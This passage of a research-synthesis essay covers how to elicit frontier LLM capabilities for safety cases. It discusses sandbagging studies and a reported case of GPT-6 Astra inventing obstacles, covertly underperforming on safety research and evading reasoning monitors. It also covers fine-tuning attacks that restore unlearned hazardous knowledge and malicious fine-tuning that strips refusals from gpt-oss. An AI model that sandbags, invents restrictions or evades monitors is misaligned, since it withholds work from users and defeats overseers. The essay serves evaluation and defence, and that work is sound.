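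The problem is getting worse, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did. A test with a token budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore miss much of what this year's can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and recommends comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range. Its experiments also let models submit answers repeatedly, sometimes with feedback on whether the last one was correct. Repeated attempts are probably more realistic in a cyber test than in a biological one, because an attacker breaking into a computer learns at once whether an attempt worked, while someone growing a pathogen might wait weeks to find out.

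Extra computing time doesn't always help. On the healthcare benchmark HealthBench, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. But larger budgets also raised scores by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. A developer therefore can't assume that scores on a knowledge test will level off early, and has to run the test at several budgets to show that they have stopped rising.

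Even a very large token budget may not show everything a model can do. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks and still expected more tokens to improve the results. The model failed to complete an attack on industrial equipment because it got stuck on the ordinary computers it had to get through first. The failure was therefore poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, but a table of results would have shown only that it failed.

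### Testing the methods on locked models

Better tools and more time may not change the score of a model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. To find out which elicitation methods would expose sandbagging, researchers need a positive control, which is a model they know is underperforming. They usually use a password-locked model, trained to do badly unless its prompt contains a particular string of text. They can measure the model's full ability with the password, compare it with the locked score, and see how much of the gap a method recovers without the password.

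Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used such models in a contest between two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. A blue team had to identify those two without knowing how many there were. It first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal values, and classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models. It said it was confident that only one model was fit for deployment, but that model was underperforming on several tests.

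Prompting misled the blue team most. The team tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, but the honest models often improved as much as the underperforming ones. Probes, simple classifiers for signs of deception in a model's internal values, did better. They gave consistently high readings for one of the two underperforming models, but they were also triggered by harmless habits of speech in an honest one, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

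The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned four of the five, each on a single correct worked answer from one of the tests, and didn't get to the fifth. This fully recovered the hidden ability of the model that underperformed broadly, and the team then identified that model. The other underperforming model did so only on a set of cyber tasks, and the team ran out of time before training any model on those. When the researchers did so afterwards, that model's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The blue team's final result was two models out of five.

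The same experiment shows why a jump in score after fine-tuning is hard to interpret. The password raised the second model's cyber score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain came from something other than removing the lock. An honest model gained 10 points on difficult science questions. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the worked answer. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, and they advise developers to train on the test task whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

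Two substitutes for that training didn't work reliably. Fine-tuning on a different test helped the model that underperformed broadly but not the one that underperformed only on cyber tasks. Anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to answer harmful requests and is one way to make a helpful-only model, cut refusals to almost zero but didn't improve any model's performance, and most scores fell. A helpful-only model may therefore still underperform, and the training that produced it may even have weakened it. Developers can check for this weakening by comparing its scores on ordinary benchmarks with those of the released version.

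### Recovering ability without retraining

Fine-tuning needs correct answers, and training on those from a hazard benchmark could teach the model the knowledge that evaluators are testing for. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, avoid this by editing the values that a model computes as it answers. They compare these values when the model performs honestly and when it holds back, and find the direction in which the two sets differ most consistently. Then, at a few layers, they set the values' position along that direction to what it is when the model performs honestly. The edit is the same for every question, so it can't supply any answers.

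On eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94–101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning did. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. A direction found with primary-school science questions also recovered about 90% of the hidden ability on WMDP, so evaluators could look for hazardous knowledge without showing the model any.

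The method is seriously limited because it needs a few examples of the model performing honestly. The researchers could get these with the password, but without it they recovered only about 28% of the gap. A direction taken from a model that had merely been told to do badly was also useless on a model trained to do badly, so evaluators would need honest examples that match how the model came to withhold its abilities.

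Le and colleagues also tested a password-locked model that had been through circuit-breaking, further training that disrupts the model's internal activations as it runs. With the password, its accuracy was within four percentage points of the original model's. Without it, their own method recovered nothing, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. A model can therefore still have an ability that fine-tuning fails to bring back. On another circuit-broken model, their method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they graded the model's choice of letter, but much of the model's text was incoherent, and they put the real recovery at 35%.

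Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. When four models were instructed to underperform, groups of heads that normally worked together became less coordinated. Switching off the heads that changed most recovered part of the ability, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly. Training small adjustments to those heads on correct answers recovered much more. On WMDP, this raised one model's score from about 25% to 61%, slightly above the 59% that ordinary fine-tuning reached.

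They also tried several methods on two password-locked Mistral models, and these results are hard to square with the others.

| Method | Taylor and colleagues, two underperforming models | Le and colleagues, eleven locked models | Niyigaba and colleagues, two locked models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Unreliable | Not compared | 50–58% accuracy |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | Full recovery | 90–103% of the gap | 18–39% accuracy |
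| Random noise in the weights | Small gains, sometimes with no lock to remove | At most 3% of the gap | About 16% accuracy |
| Targeted changes inside the model | Not compared | 94–101% of the gap | About 52% accuracy |

Prompting was unreliable in the auditing game, but simple prompts, such as five worked examples, easily beat fine-tuning on the Mistral models. The studies used different locks and training settings, which may explain the disagreement, but an evaluator with an unfamiliar model won't know which case it resembles. Fine-tuning was also erratic. After fine-tuning, one of the models instructed to underperform averaged 77% accuracy on a set of science questions over five trials, give or take 32 points. One unsuccessful run is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do better. A developer should run several methods more than once and report the best result.

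### A model that held back without anyone intending it

In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's models, was inventing obstacles and abandoning working solutions when they used it for safety research. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI published an investigation in November, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in detail in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

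OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

Refusals explain only a little of this six-point gap, so an evaluator who removed only the refusals would have missed most of the problem. When OpenAI left out the runs in which Astra openly refused, the gap was still 5 points. Leaving out those in which its written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help reduced the gap to 4.7 points. It nearly disappeared, falling to 0.75 points, only when OpenAI left out every run with even a brief ethical doubt in the reasoning.

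OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's covert underperformance as well. According to the company's post, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform in most of the sessions that staff had complained about. In employees' everyday use, OpenAI found that the model explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures are probably underestimates because they count only the cases in which the model wrote down its decision.

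OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities in order to influence whether the company deployed it. OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious, though it couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in the model's reasoning. The motive makes little immediate difference to someone reading a hazard score, because the score is too low either way, but it does affect how evaluators should write their prompts. The gap grew by half when OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, so evaluators who surround a dangerous task with warnings may unintentionally lower the score.

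These were coding tasks, and the gap could be larger or smaller on a weapons benchmark. But questions about weapons seem at least as likely to raise ethical doubts. Evaluators can use OpenAI's design to check for a gap, by writing harmless and alarming versions of tasks that need the same skill and comparing the scores.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. According to the newsletter Transformer, Astra mentioned much more often than Sol in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this made its tests of the model less useful. GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of awareness, according to the OpenAI system card discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Evaluators can count such remarks, but the international network warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. OpenAI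 also found that Astra could evade monitors of its reasoning, mostly when researchers had instructed it to. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in some of those tests the model avoided detection while deliberately underperforming.

### Are locked models too easy?

Most of the evidence that evaluators can recover hidden abilities comes from models that researchers locked on purpose. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to unlock than one that hides its abilities without being made to. That kind of model might perform well whenever it recognised training and underperform the rest of the time. Or, under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, it might never make a good one. Both underperforming models in the game also came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers, which many dangerous tasks don't.

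The objection applies much less to detection. The red team trained its models to underperform automatically, without needing to reason about it. A model that had to work out when and how to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning. The auditing game may therefore make sandbagging look harder to detect than it usually would be, and easier to remove.

Le and colleagues partly answer the objection by testing models that learned to underperform through reinforcement learning and had no password. Their method recovered 95–101% of the gap when the model only had to choose an answer, but it failed in three of four usable trials when the model had learned to underperform while writing freely.

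Astra is the closest to a natural case of underperformance. OpenAI found that one set of training data had made the model more inclined to invent restrictions. When it subtracted the effect of that data from the finished model's weights, Astra completed more of the safety tasks and the gap disappeared. This is encouraging because a change to the weights reversed underperformance that nobody had planned. But OpenAI had training records that an outside evaluator wouldn't have, and it still couldn't establish the cause.

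The successes so far are limited evidence that fine-tuning reliably recovers hidden abilities. It recovered the ability of both underperforming models in the auditing game, but by a rough calculation, two successes in two attempts give a 95% lower bound of only 22% on its success rate. Le and colleagues' main experiment had eleven successes in eleven attempts, which gives a bound of 76%. At that cautious rate, a fine-tuning run that reveals nothing would divide the odds that the model has a hidden ability by about four. This estimate assumes that a model that naturally underperforms resembles those eleven, and the circuit-broken models show that a locked model need not resemble them.

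Recovering an ability is strong evidence that the model already had it, at least where the recovery method couldn't have taught it, but failing to recover one is only modest evidence that the model lacked it.

### What to write down

To judge a low score, a reader of a safety case needs to know how hard the evaluators tried to raise it. The international network asks evaluators to keep full logs, the exact version of the model, and the settings they tried and discarded. A safety case that rests on a hazard benchmark needs somewhat more than this.

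| What the developer records | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Which version it tested, which safeguards were on, and how that version scored on ordinary benchmarks | Whether removing refusals also weakened the model |
| Every prompt, tool and setting it tried, and the questions it used for tuning | Whether the final score came from the best setup and from fresh questions |
| Scores at several token budgets | Whether performance was still rising when the test stopped |
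| The stopping rule, with its date, and the cause of each failed run | Whether easily fixed failures remain in the score |
| The result of every fine-tuning run, with the amount and kind of data | Whether one unlucky run hid an ability, or the training taught it |
| Results of the same methods on a locked model of similar size | Whether the methods could have found a hidden ability |
| Scores on harmless and alarming versions of the same tasks, and any remarks about being tested | Whether the model held back because of the subject or the setting |
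| The evaluators' expertise, hours and spending | Whether a likely attacker could try harder |

The evaluators should also state that they know of no easy way to raise the score much further, and how much improvement their safety margin allows for. Another team can then test both statements by trying to beat the score. If that team beats it by more than the margin, the developer has to revise the case, even though the model hasn't changed.

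## Does removed knowledge return when the weights are changed?

Fine-tuning can bring back an ability that researchers have locked behind a password. Unlearning differs because the developer claims that the knowledge is gone. If it is, a small change to the weights shouldn't restore it. Tampering attacks test this, and they have restored the knowledge in most of the unlearned models that researchers have tried them on.

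### Eleven attacks on eight unlearning methods

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget hazardous biology with eight unlearning methods, using 1,600 passages from the WMDP documents. They saved eight versions during each method's training and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

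They then attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the input, for example by searching automatically for a string of text that raised the score. The other six tampered with the model. Two altered its internal values as it read a question, one deleted some of its weights, and three trained it further, two on biology papers and one on ordinary encyclopaedia text. Each attack had to work on any question, so it couldn't succeed by forcing one answer.

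The table shows the best version from six of the eight methods. The last column shows the points that tampering restored divided by the points that unlearning had removed.

| Model | Conversation quality (0 to 1) | WMDP biology score | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | – |
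| ELM | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 102% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 91% |
| PB&J | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 85% |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 70% |
| Gradient difference | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 93% |
| TAR | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 19% |

Results for representation rerouting show that testing with prompts alone can be badly misleading. The best of five input attacks raised the hazard-benchmark score by only two points, while tampering raised it by 40. The method also ranked first on Che and colleagues' measure of unlearning, which subtracts damage to general ability from the hazardous knowledge removed.

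The fine-tuning attacks were small, using at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points against six of the eight methods.

TAR, which was designed to withstand fine-tuning, was the only method that did. But the TAR model could barely write fluent text, so its resistance is of little use to a developer releasing a product. Gradient difference damaged the model about as badly, yet still let nearly all the knowledge return.

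Two of the fine-tuning attacks used biology papers, so part of the gain could be new learning. *Deep Ignorance* avoided this problem by training a circuit-broken model (one treated with representation rerouting) on encyclopaedia text. The safeguard quickly stopped working, so the knowledge had probably been there all along. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes RMU-style unlearning as adding so much noise to a model's internal values that it obscures the model's knowledge. A little training may be enough to remove that noise.

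This seems to conflict with Le and colleagues' finding that a circuit-broken model largely withstood fine-tuning. But their model also had a password lock, and the studies used different training data.

### Why tamper with a closed model?

Che and colleagues argue that these results matter even for a closed model, whose API users can't change its weights, because nobody can search all the possible prompts. There are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Structural engineers handle a similar uncertainty by designing a building for several times the load they expect. Fine-tuning tests could give a similar safety margin, provided that fine-tuning reliably draws out at least as much removed knowledge as any prompt would.

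In this experiment, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then ran its own input attack, which it had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. The second figure is more useful because the attacks that will matter after release are ones the developer hasn't seen.

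If fine-tuning fails to raise a model's score, prompts probably won't raise it much either. But fine-tuning may still work when prompts don't. Fine-tuning took the ELM model to 0.71, while the best prompt reached only 0.38. That result shows that the knowledge is still in the model and that a better prompt might elicit it, but it doesn't show that users can extract it. The developer can no longer make an inability argument, and has to design the other safeguards as if the model knew the material.

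Milder tampering, such as deleting weights or training on harmless text, may help predict which models are vulnerable to prompt attacks. It tended to work on the same models that prompt attacks, including AISI's secret attack, worked on. When Che and colleagues predicted how well the worst input attack would work from the results of four other attacks, including tampering among the four raised the correlation only modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83.

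The count of 65 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All the models descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and most come in groups of eight from the same training run. If the versions within a group always behaved alike, the experiment would amount to about eight independent trials, and eight successes out of eight would give a 95% lower bound of only 69%. Che and colleagues saw the same pattern in nine models that other people had fine-tuned, eight of them to refuse harmful requests. Those were also Llama-3-8B models.

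The failures of RMU and ELM probably carry over to much larger models, since a developer has no particular reason to expect better results there. The finding that fine-tuning recovers more than prompts do is less certain to carry over. A more capable model can follow long and complicated prompts that an 8-billion-parameter model can't, so prompts might draw out relatively more from it than 16 training steps do. A developer who wants to use fine-tuning as a cautious upper bound on what prompts can recover should first check that the bound holds on its own model.

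### Resistance, collapse and the choice of attack

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared twelve unlearning methods and ran the same modest relearning attack on eleven of the resulting models, all built from Llama-3.1-8B. Among the methods that had left general ability intact, RMU and its variant Adaptive-RMU looked best before the attack. They had cut accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions by 48% and 54%, but after the attack accuracy rose by 27 and 30 percentage points.

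The models regained roughly all the accuracy that unlearning had removed. Ataee and Triantafillou report that another method's 55% cut brought accuracy down to chance, so the original model must have scored about 56%. Adaptive-RMU had therefore removed about 30 points, and all 30 came back. The methods that seemed best had the largest recoveries because a method that removes little accuracy leaves little to recover. This makes recovery easier to compare as a share of the loss than in points.

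Three other methods regained at most 1.2 points, but their models had collapsed, with large losses on questions unrelated to weapons, so the low figure is not evidence of resistance. Another three regained nothing because they had removed very little.

Ataee and Triantafillou's tool, TRIAGE, helps distinguish these cases. It measures how much unlearning has changed the model's sensitivity to small weight changes, separately for hazardous text, related harmless text and general text. On general text, sensitivity changed by 11% or more in the collapsed models but by only 0.24% with RMU. Models whose sensitivity changed more on hazardous text also recovered more hazardous knowledge, so a large internal change isn't evidence of lasting removal. But the study covered only eleven models, and the correlation may simply reflect that methods which removed more knowledge left more to recover.

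Other defences are meant to make the model hard to retrain. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested ten earlier defences at five learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. They counted the steps until a model passed 60% on WMDP's biology questions. At the lowest rate, the TAR model still scored only 31% after 510 steps. At five times that rate it passed 60% in about 126 steps, and at the highest rate in about 66. The RMU model took about 23 steps at the highest rate, so TAR does slow an attacker down, but its good result in Che and colleagues' table depended partly on the attack's settings. Rosati and colleagues found no earlier defence that held up when they varied the learning rate.

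They then built a stronger defence, SpecDef, and proved that it has a limit. Training has to take smaller steps where the slope of the error changes sharply as the weights move. SpecDef makes those changes much sharper by multiplying the largest components of a few weight matrices by a huge factor, and it adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. With a factor of 10,000, attempts to retrain an unlearned Llama model wrecked the model within about ten steps at every learning rate they tried.

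An attacker who understands the defence can spread a factor M over k layers, so that each carries only the k-th root of M. In an experiment by Rosati and colleagues, a factor of a million spread over three layers became 100 in each, and training worked again. This makes the model larger in proportion to k. Undoing a factor of ten million in a model with 360 million parameters increased the parameter count about tenfold and lengthened each training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Rosati and colleagues prove that the same weakness affects a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. They recommend such defences against people who remove safeguards by accident, but not against skilled attackers.

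Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) report the best recent result for resistance in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. Their method, BECON, also changes the shape of the error, but it flattens the region around the released weights so that the first steps of harmful training bring little improvement. They added it to the unlearning method NPO and tried to restore the biology knowledge.

| Relearning attack | WMDP biology accuracy, NPO alone | NPO with BECON |
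|---|---|---|
| Three passes through the data | 51% | 26% |
| 60 examples | 63% | 36% |

The first row is impressive because 26% is about chance. But the attacks were light, and BECON did less well when Nguyen and colleagues used it to protect a model's refusals and attacked for longer. After five passes through harmful examples, the model protected by BECON gave harmful answers to 1% of requests, compared with 43% for TAR. After 100 passes, the rates were 53% for BECON and 55% for TAR. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

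### Filtering the data before training

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of its two filters dropped every document with at least two terms from a list of biological vocabulary, about 8 to 9% of the total. General ability didn't measurably decline.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, over 10,000 steps. Earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps, but these models resisted throughout. The 10,000 steps were the length of the attack, though later papers sometimes cite them as the number needed to restore the knowledge. Training on encyclopaedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores at all, although the same text had quickly undone circuit-breaking. One would expect this difference if the filtered models lacked the knowledge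 and the circuit-broken model still had it but didn't show it.

Rosati and colleagues got a much less encouraging result from the strictly filtered model. At their highest learning rate it passed 60% in about 126 steps, though at a third of that rate it had reached only 48% after 510. *Deep Ignorance* used stricter versions of the test than Rosati and colleagues, on whose version the filtered model scored 41% before the attack, well above chance. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored only about 50% on the ordinary test, so an attack that reached 60% did more than restore what the filter had removed. Some of the gain may have been skill at multiple-choice tests. Even so, *Deep Ignorance* ran its fine-tuning attacks at only one learning rate, so its 10,000-step result is specific to that attack.

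Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information it is given. A filtered model did well on an open-book test, in which each question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit-breaking blocked this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with an open-book test. Filtering seems to work better for precise facts than for general tendencies. For example, models trained without toxic text haven't been consistently harder to make toxic.

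Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured how much fine-tuning it takes to undo data filtering. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences instead of words, and developers usually publish their weights. The researchers trained such models at five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the data. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size.

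| Parameters | Computing for full recovery, in exaFLOPs (10^18 operations) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The cost assumes $4 an hour for an H100, a common AI chip, running at about a third of its full speed. The figures for the smaller models come from applying the same assumptions to the paper's computing estimates. At every model size, recovery took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in the original training.

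Larger models cost more to restore, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become an obstacle for much larger ones. It would have to grow a great deal, since a hundred times the highest figure in the table is still under $8,000. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and their tests measure predictions about proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. For the language models in *Deep Ignorance*, they estimate that one full fine-tuning attack would cost about $50 if the attacker already had the data.

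### Steps, data and money

A single relearning result can depend heavily on where the attack stopped. *Deep Ignorance*'s 10,000 steps is one example, and *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports a more extreme one. After retraining on ten examples, one model showed the unwanted behaviour in only 2–3% of tests, and a developer who stopped there could have reported that the unlearning had worked. After twenty-five examples, the model showed the behaviour in 88% of tests.

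*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the removed knowledge eventually returned with every method it tested, but at different speeds. A safety case should therefore report a recovery curve, which plots the score against the amount of retraining. The curve also makes methods easy to compare. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), a model unlearned with the paper's new method took 820 steps to regain 90% of the original performance, compared with 290 for an older method.

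If a model's hazard score stays flat during fine-tuning, that is evidence of robustness only if the attack could have recovered the knowledge. *Distance Is Not Enough* tried one training algorithm that recovered nothing from any model and another that ruined every model, so neither could show which model was more robust. Evaluators therefore need to run the same attack on a positive control, at several learning rates, and check that the target model can still write coherently afterwards.

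Fine-tuning attack tests also need a curve for a model that never learned the material, to show how much more easily the unlearned model picks it up. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes this curve, which stays low throughout the attack.

Unlearning can at best return a model to the state of one that had never seen the data, and Maiwald and colleagues taught such models what they had missed for less than $80. To make an attack more expensive than that, a developer would have to add a defence that actively hinders training, and such defences have so far only delayed attackers. Computing cost is therefore unlikely to be the main barrier for models of these sizes whose weights anyone can download. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the code, hardware and skill to run several thousand.

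Getting the data may be much harder. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, about four thousand times the estimated computing cost of one attack. It suggests that an attacker could need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to collect good training data on a dangerous subject. It also suggests that hazardous material may be harder to assemble than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute.

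Restricting access to dangerous data protects a filtered model much better than an unlearned one. If the knowledge is still in the weights, an attacker may need only a few dozen examples, or some encyclopaedia text with no hazardous content, to recover it, so the restriction does little. An attacker has to find the dangerous data to teach it to a model that never had the knowledge, so restricting access might work.

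Maiwald and colleagues did not include the cost of finding data in their estimates, because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. They favour controlling access to such data, or to the models. In their experiments, removing some viral families from the training data mostly affected predictions about those families, which suggests that models can't easily make up for the missing data by generalising from other families.

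In one of their experiments, however, a filtered model regained a good part of the missing ability without any of the withheld data. They fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. This closed 63% of the gap on one benchmark for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 33% on another. An unfiltered model given the same training still performed better.

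Unlike the cost of computing, the cost of data also falls only on the first attacker. Once someone publishes a suitable dataset or the retrained weights, later attackers can recover the knowledge at almost no cost. A developer whose safety case relies on recovery being expensive therefore has to specify which data an attacker would need, show that it is hard to obtain, and revise the case if the data leaks.

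## How dangerous could someone make an open-weight model?

An attack that restores removed knowledge has fully succeeded when the model regains the score it had before the mitigation. But someone who holds the weights can keep training the model until it is better at a dangerous task than its developer ever made it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that attackers can undo a model's safety training or fine-tune the model to do as well as possible at something harmful.

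Evaluators who test whether a model's lost ability can be restored can report how much of the lost score came back. If they try to push a model beyond its original ability, they have no earlier score to treat as the limit, so the result depends on how much skill, data and money they put in. They can compare that result only with human experts, other models, or a danger threshold set beforehand. OpenAI uses the term "malicious fine-tuning" for a developer training its own model to be as dangerous as possible in one field to estimate the worst case. The inability argument set out by Clymer and colleagues requires much the same test.

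### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, over safety concerns. Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the models in August, and anyone can now download their weights.

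Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly estimated harm by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this measures only the version the developer released. Using the larger gpt-oss model, they played the part of an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect data on harmful subjects and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

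That last assumption depends less on money than it seems to. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At $4 an hour, this comes to about $8.4 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. This attacker probably lacks expertise, data, and money for failed attempts. Few such attackers may exist, but it still makes sense to assume one, because a single professional team could strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

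Wallace and colleagues first removed the model's refusals, using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general science questions. They then tried to improve its ability in one field at a time. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data. The data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so WMDP could no longer be used to test this model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden string, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

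They compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below High. In biology, a model is rated High if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat.

One biology test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss model scored 0.0 on it because it refused every question. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The table shows the fine-tuned model's scores on all four of OpenAI's biology tests.

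| Biology test | Expert baseline | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with rival open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | About level with all three |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
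| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The one result in which gpt-oss scored above o3 is fragile. Wallace and colleagues got it from a nearly finished version of the model. The model card covers the released version and reports a higher score for o3 on the same test, by 1.2 points according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

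SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio also tested the model by hand and on longer tasks, and judged it less reliable than o3 overall.

The training did very little to improve cybersecurity performance. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that they stayed three points below o3's. On simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

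### How close did the training come to the worst case?

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and training the model to browse. The study is therefore better evidence of what gpt-oss could already do with a search engine and no refusals than of how far specialist training can raise a model's ability. Either there was little more to gain from specialist training, or Wallace and colleagues didn't have enough data for it. They list their small training sets among the study's main limitations.

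The researchers also tried asking many copies of the model the same biology question and taking the most common answer, but this didn't raise its scores. They then checked whether gpt-oss knew less biology because OpenAI had filtered hazardous documents from its training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. It did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut. They infer that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology, but they didn't try putting the filtered documents back.

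I would trust the cybersecurity ceiling less.

The model mostly failed there by misjudging how long commands would take, mishandling its tools or abandoning promising approaches, and better software around the model might prevent some of these failures. Wallace and colleagues concede that their software was simple. They also estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts would probably expose an attacker on a live network, but not one searching for flaws in a private copy of the software. To show that the training itself was strong enough, evaluators would have to demonstrate that it raises another model's score.

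OpenAI asked outside reviewers SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, it added a protocol test whose questions weren't online. One of the urgent recommendations it declined was to use stronger agent software in all the evaluations. OpenAI had tried this in some of them and expected little benefit from doing so in the rest.

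### Does the argument for release hold?

OpenAI considered the release acceptable because gpt-oss didn't reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity even after malicious fine-tuning, and because some existing open model already came close to the fine-tuned version on most biology tests.

The first reason depends heavily on OpenAI's rating of o3. If fine-tuned gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, and o3 is below High, then gpt-oss is below High too. But the two models performed about equally in SecureBio's tests, and some of OpenAI's own results have margins of error several points wide, so almost all of the safety margin is the gap between o3 and High. In biology that gap may not have been large, because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High when it released gpt-oss. If OpenAI had underrated o3, it would have underrated gpt-oss as well, and more careful fine-tuning would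 not have revealed the mistake.

The same ability can also be more dangerous in an open-weight model. OpenAI can monitor o3's users and withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can do neither. A developer can revise the safety case for either kind of model as prompting and tools improve, but if the new case fails, it can restrict only a hosted model.

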